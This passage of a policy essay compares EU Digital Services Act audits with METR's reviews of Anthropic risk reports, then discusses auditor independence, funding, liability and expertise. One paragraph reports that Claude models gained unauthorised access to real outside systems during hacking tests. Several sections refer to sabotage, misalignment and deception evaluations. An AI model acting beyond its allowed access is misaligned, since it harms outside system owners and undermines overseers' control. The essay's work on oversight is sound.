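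The Commission may have considered audits even where the table lists "None", because it announces decisions in short summaries and keeps most evidence private. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission did not publish the X decision, and that the text is public only because the US House of Representatives released it. The full decisions on Temu and AliExpress may cite audits too. But on the public record, test purchases, trials and information requests have done far more to establish breaches than audit opinions.

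### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI developers do not yet receive formal verdicts like these. The nearest equivalent is METR's reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. In most of these reviews, it judges whether Anthropic's argument is sound rather than building its own case from scratch.

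#### What METR concluded

The series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Five months later, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

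METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that models automating AI research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives two of the reasons. Anthropic had relied on surveys of its staff, although METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A test for full automation would miss a laboratory that doubled its pace while people still made the main decisions.

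By November METR had reviewed the same section of the August report, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could report both findings in its own words, but none of the DSA's three verdicts would convey both well. "Positive with comments" would hide the doubt about the threshold, and "negative" would suggest a danger that METR did not find.

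#### What Anthropic withheld

METR's terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a short review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their access was much narrower than a DSA auditor's.

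Anthropic redacted far more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since describing how to speed up AI research could increase the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

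One disclosed difference shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public August report, the company put the effect below a factor of two. In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was compatible with all this, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

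METR handles redactions better than the DSA does in one respect, because it has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. In November it also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers of a DSA audit see blacked-out passages without any such statement. The Commission could require one from every auditor at almost no cost and without revealing any secrets.

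#### What Anthropic changed

METR reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines of the second (METR, 2026). It also published two reviews of the February Risk Report, one of the original and one based on changes it expected Anthropic to make. The criticisms of the staff surveys and of the narrow focus on full automation come from the second review, so the planned changes had not satisfied METR on those points. Publishing both reviews let readers see which problems Anthropic had dealt with, whereas platforms' auditors usually publish only the final result.

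The clearest effect of METR's review came before METR had concluded anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can therefore reveal incidents that a company's own check missed.

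#### What should follow a critical review

Anthropic chose to have these reviews done. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that appoints some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time of Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In October the company went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

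Better access will help METR find problems, but it does not oblige Anthropic to respond to them. If AI developers had to write implementation reports, as the DSA requires of platforms, they would have a month to accept each criticism or explain publicly why they disagreed. Anthropic, for example, would have to state whether it now thinks its July models had crossed the early warning threshold and, if so, which precautions it should have taken. A company can use such a report to refuse, as X did, but regulators and the public would at least have its reasons in writing and could judge them.

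## Who the auditors are and who pays them

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform chooses its own auditor, pays the fee and may hire a different firm the next year. AI developers have even more control, because they can usually decide whether to give reviewers access at all. Both arrangements make reviewers dependent on the companies they review.

### The conditions on platform auditors

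Article 37 of the DSA tries to limit this dependence. An auditor must meet five conditions:

- It has no conflict of interest with the platform. In particular, it has not sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it promises not to do so in the 12 months afterwards.
- It has not carried out DSA audits of the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
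- Its fee does not depend on the result.
- It has proven expertise in risk management, along with technical competence.
- It has proven objectivity and professional ethics, based in particular on codes of practice or professional standards.

These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, such as a platform promising a bonus for a positive opinion or a firm auditing a complaints system it designed a few months earlier. But the platform can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. An accounting firm can also sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, and may not want to risk losing that income. The expertise condition is also loose. It doesn't specify any machine learning skills, and no public body licenses firms to do DSA audits.

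### Three firms and 17 audits

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, by the DSA Observatory's count. All three are Big Four accounting firms, which already had large audit staffs and an established method.

A large firm should find it easier than a small one to upset a client, because it can afford to lose the fee. In the first round, however, the three firms showed little sign of being bolder for this reason. The only negative conclusions on risk duties came from FTI Consulting, which audited X. The three firms also belong to the industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on duties under investigation, so a platform that switched between them would probably meet the same policy.

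### X replaces its auditor

Of the nineteen services that have published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between rounds. X refused FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, then hired BDO. BDO is another member of the coalition and followed its advice. The DSA Observatory says X could expect BDO to withhold its opinions, and asks whether the DSA has already fallen victim to "audit capture".

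Choosing an auditor for the verdict it is likely to give is called auditor shopping. The case that X did this rests on the order of events and on the fact that X could have predicted BDO's silence from the coalition's published guidance. But X might instead have wanted a cheaper firm or one with more staff, since FTI had dropped a planned test of X's recommender system for lack of resources. BDO's overall opinion was also negative, so X did not obtain a clean report. AliExpress changed auditors after a disclaimer rather than a negative conclusion on its risk duties, which shows that platforms may switch for other reasons.

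Changing auditors is lawful, and some other EU audit regimes require it at intervals because a long relationship can make an auditor too comfortable. But the law sets the date of a compulsory rotation, whereas X chose to change auditors after a critical report. That timing justifies suspicion but does not prove a motive.

A disclosure rule would give outsiders more information when a platform changes auditors. When a company listed in the US changes its financial auditor, it has to report any recent disagreements with the former auditor, which then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. If the DSA had a similar rule, X would have had to explain the change and FTI could have replied.

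### How the fee can affect the verdict

An auditor can become lenient without anybody lying or offering a bribe:

1. The company compares several firms and agrees the scope and fee with the one it prefers.
2. During the audit, the auditor meets questions with more than one defensible answer, such as whether a reply within 72 hours is "timely".
3. A strict answer may cost the auditor next year's contract. A lenient answer costs it nothing unless someone later shows that it was wrong.
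4. Other firms see which auditors keep their clients, and adjust their own judgement.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to be lenient can be. Suppose an auditor earns €1 million a year from a platform and could keep the work for nine more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 5% to 30%, the auditor's expected loss is 25% of €9 million, or €2.25 million in fees. If a lenient report carries a 5% chance that somebody exposes a serious mistake, which would cost the auditor €10 million, the expected loss is €0.5 million. The auditor is therefore better off financially writing the lenient report.

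Real auditors also care about their reputation and professional duties, but the example helps compare remedies because each remedy changes a different number in it.

#### Rotation

Rotation reduces the future income an auditor can lose. If the law allowed an auditor only three years with each platform, a first-year auditor would have only two more years of fees to lose. Its expected loss from a harsh report would fall to €0.5 million, the same as from a lenient one. The DSA's ten-year limit is too long to have much effect.

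If the limit on how long an auditor can work for one company is short, the auditor leaves just as it has learned how the company's systems work. A short limit also achieves less in a market with few firms, where an auditor that is strict with one client hopes to win its next contract from that client's competitor. AI developers would have even fewer qualified auditors to rotate between.

#### Assignment by a regulator

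If a regulator appoints the auditor and the company can't dismiss it, the auditor can write a harsh report without risking its contract. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's AI law, argues that rules on conflicts of interest are not enough while developers choose their own assessors, because that choice reproduces the bias those rules are meant to prevent.

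Having the regulator assign auditors addresses the problem more directly than rotating them does, but it makes the auditors dependent on the regulator. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might prefer lenient auditors, and one in a public dispute with a company might prefer harsh ones. Drawing auditors by lot from an approved list would reduce the government's influence, as long as the list contained enough competent firms.

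#### A levy

A levy would make companies pay into a common fund, which would then pay the auditors. This arrangement matters most for small evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many of them could become directly dependent on money from the companies whose products they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation and funding, and the European think tank interface wants public grants to help build the market.

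Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit of an AI developer costs $1 million or more, so auditing six companies once a year might cost upwards of $6 million, a modest sum. Under the DSA, the Commission already charges platforms a yearly fee for its supervision, and a similar fee could fund AI audits. But the fee would do little if each company still chose its own auditor, because the auditor would have the same reason to please it.

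Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that US brokers pay to oversee them. No single developer could dismiss such a tester, but the developers could together keep it weak if they controlled its budget.

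#### An overseer of auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of financial auditors. In the example, if inspections raised the chance of exposing a bad audit from 5% to 25%, leniency would carry an expected loss of €2.5 million and would no longer be profitable.

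The board's latest reports show better results for the six largest US audit firms, which include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO USA, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026). As with the platforms' improving audit results, better scores alone don't prove better work. A supervised firm can also do bad work for years before anyone stops it. The DSA Observatory reports that in late 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA.

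Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI auditing. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do bad work. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* argues for a private body partly because it could pay more than a government does and so attract AI specialists. It would need them because inspectors who can't tell good elicitation from bad can only check the paperwork.

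Accreditation has barely begun. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage considers an early "bronze standard". Connecticut will run a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verification organisations. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the licences, shared standards and liability rules of financial auditing developed over decades, usually after a crisis. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the history does suggest that a register of auditors is only a first step.

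#### Liability, safe harbours and insurance

Liability would make a bad audit more expensive for the auditor. In the example, the penalty would have to reach €45 million before a 5% chance of paying it outweighed the lost fees. A penalty that large could also make auditors withhold more conclusions than they already do under the DSA.

A safe harbour could counter this. Brundage and colleagues want one that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A developer would then be unable to sue an auditor merely for reporting something embarrassing, but a careless auditor would still be liable.

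Giving certified developers legal protection is riskier. In Connecticut's pilot, a certificate will help a company defend itself in court but will not shield it completely. This gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a stronger reason to prefer a lenient verifier. The protection would be safer if someone other than the developer chose the verifier.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. This should work best for harms common enough to produce claims. It works less well for an engineered pandemic, because insurers have no past claims on which to base a price, and the damage could exceed an insurer's assets.

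### Who reviews AI developers

The reviewers of AI developers are a more varied group than the platforms' auditors:

| Reviewer | Main funding | Access | Possible pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Terms agreed with each developer | Loss of access |
| Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people | Private | Agreements that include some unreleased models | Loss of access or contracts |
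| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary cooperation | Government policy and loss of access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | Government policy and loss of access |
| Accounting, consulting and testing firms | Clients' fees | Contracts | Loss of fees or other business |

In May 2026, the US centre, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with several leading developers that give it access to models before release, according to an EY policy briefing. Large service firms are also entering the field. In September, Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture for outside safety evaluations (Chen 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Under a DSA-style rule, a developer would have to check what other services such a firm sells it before hiring it as an evaluator.

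#### Access as a form of payment

METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It still depends on developers, because a group that studies unreleased models can't do its work if developers stop inviting it. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This evidence is second-hand, and Bauer-Kahan named no evaluator, but platform auditors face the same incentive.

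The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, leaves the timing and depth of external assessments to developers, advising that they may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer may know best when a test would be informative, but it could also use this control to avoid inconvenient tests. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that assessors often face barriers to accessing the systems and documents they need.

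According to a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, the research group Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them. An organisation in that position can criticise developers freely but may get less access. A legal right of access, like the one platform auditors have, would let AI auditors see inside a company without needing its goodwill.

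#### Control over publication

Access is less useful to the public if the company can suppress the findings. Developers do sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, included Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

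Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The promise is still valuable, and a neutral person with access to the full text could settle disputes over redactions.

#### Friends, former colleagues and beliefs

Amodei's proposal also creates a social problem. Maurice Chiodo, who has audited AI companies, worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to staff more than they need piles of documents. Replacing individual auditors periodically would help prevent these friendships while preserving access to staff.

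Many experts have worked for the companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, worked at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI. AVERI is a nonprofit that develops standards and methods for AI auditors but does not plan to become a regular auditor itself. Its donors include current and former staff of leading developers, and five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models. AVERI discloses these ties, and Brundage reports that no donor provides most of its money.

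Former employees know where a company might hide a problem, but they may also own its shares or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The periods would have to be short enough that qualified people still want the work.

Evaluators also face the opposite accusation, that they are too eager to find danger. Critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on catastrophic AI risks (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Sharing a belief is different from being paid, and it doesn't make a test result false. If evaluators publish their methods, sceptics can repeat the tests. An audit team whose members have different expectations is also less likely to overlook a flaw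 that favours one side.

### Different kinds of expertise

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have a necessary part to play, but that neither background qualifies someone to judge every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the division of skills supports the point:

| Background | Knows well | Could miss |
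|---|---|---|
| Accounting and assurance | Governance, controls, sampling and records | A capability that only a skilled tester can bring out |
| Trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse on platforms | How people evade bans, disguise content and coordinate accounts | A danger that no user has tried to exploit yet |
| Model evaluation | Machine learning, elicitation and ways around safeguards | A manager who overruled the safety team |
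| Security, biology and chemistry | Protection against theft, and which answers would really help build a weapon | Weaknesses in how the company makes decisions |

Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop people from getting help with a pathogen. An accountant would check which products and users the filters cover, and whether the company tested the version it released. A model evaluator would try to break through the filters and also test the model without them. A biologist would read the answers that got through, checking whether confident instructions contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment and whether even a single plain sentence solves the step that defeats most attackers. Someone from trust and safety would ask what happens if an attacker splits the request across five accounts or returns under a new name after a ban.

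Brundage said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that auditors could form "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. None of these groups could support the developer's claim alone. A commercial version of this approach already exists for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.

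#### What a joint team needs

Chiodo thinks an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work of the roles left out. This is sensible for an audit of a whole company but excessive for a narrow audit. For example, a team that checks only whether the filters were running doesn't need an expert in training data.

If an accounting firm hires the evaluators on a joint team as subcontractors and signs the report, it could soften their findings to keep the client. The report should therefore identify who reached each technical conclusion and include any disagreement. Conflict-of-interest rules should cover every member, since a team is not independent if its only biologist also advises the developer.

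Some team members may need security clearance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors can be especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. A government specialist could judge how useful a model's answer is for building a weapon and give the rest of the team only the conclusion, but the team would then have to take it on trust.

Qualified staff are scarce and expensive, partly because AI companies can outbid auditors for them. As a rough guide to the cost, AVERI aims to raise $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit would pay a team of five for roughly seven weeks to three months.

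### How outside assessment could go wrong

A skilled, independent team can still produce a useless audit if it is asked the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

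Audits of AI developers could go wrong in similar ways. A team chosen for its knowledge of weapons might never ask how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager. A company could also show a court a favourable report without mentioning that the auditor examined only one product.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommended matching the degree of independence to the purpose of the assessment. A developer looking for bugs before a release may learn most from testers who work closely with its engineers, but those testers would be a poor choice to assure the public that the product is safe. The organisation also wants assessors to disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and warns against pursuing narrow questions at the expense of broader inquiry.

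Desai points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The six companies that signed it could address part of this when they hire their auditors this month by publishing the scope of each contract, any other business they have with the auditor and the auditor's right to report unfavorable findings.
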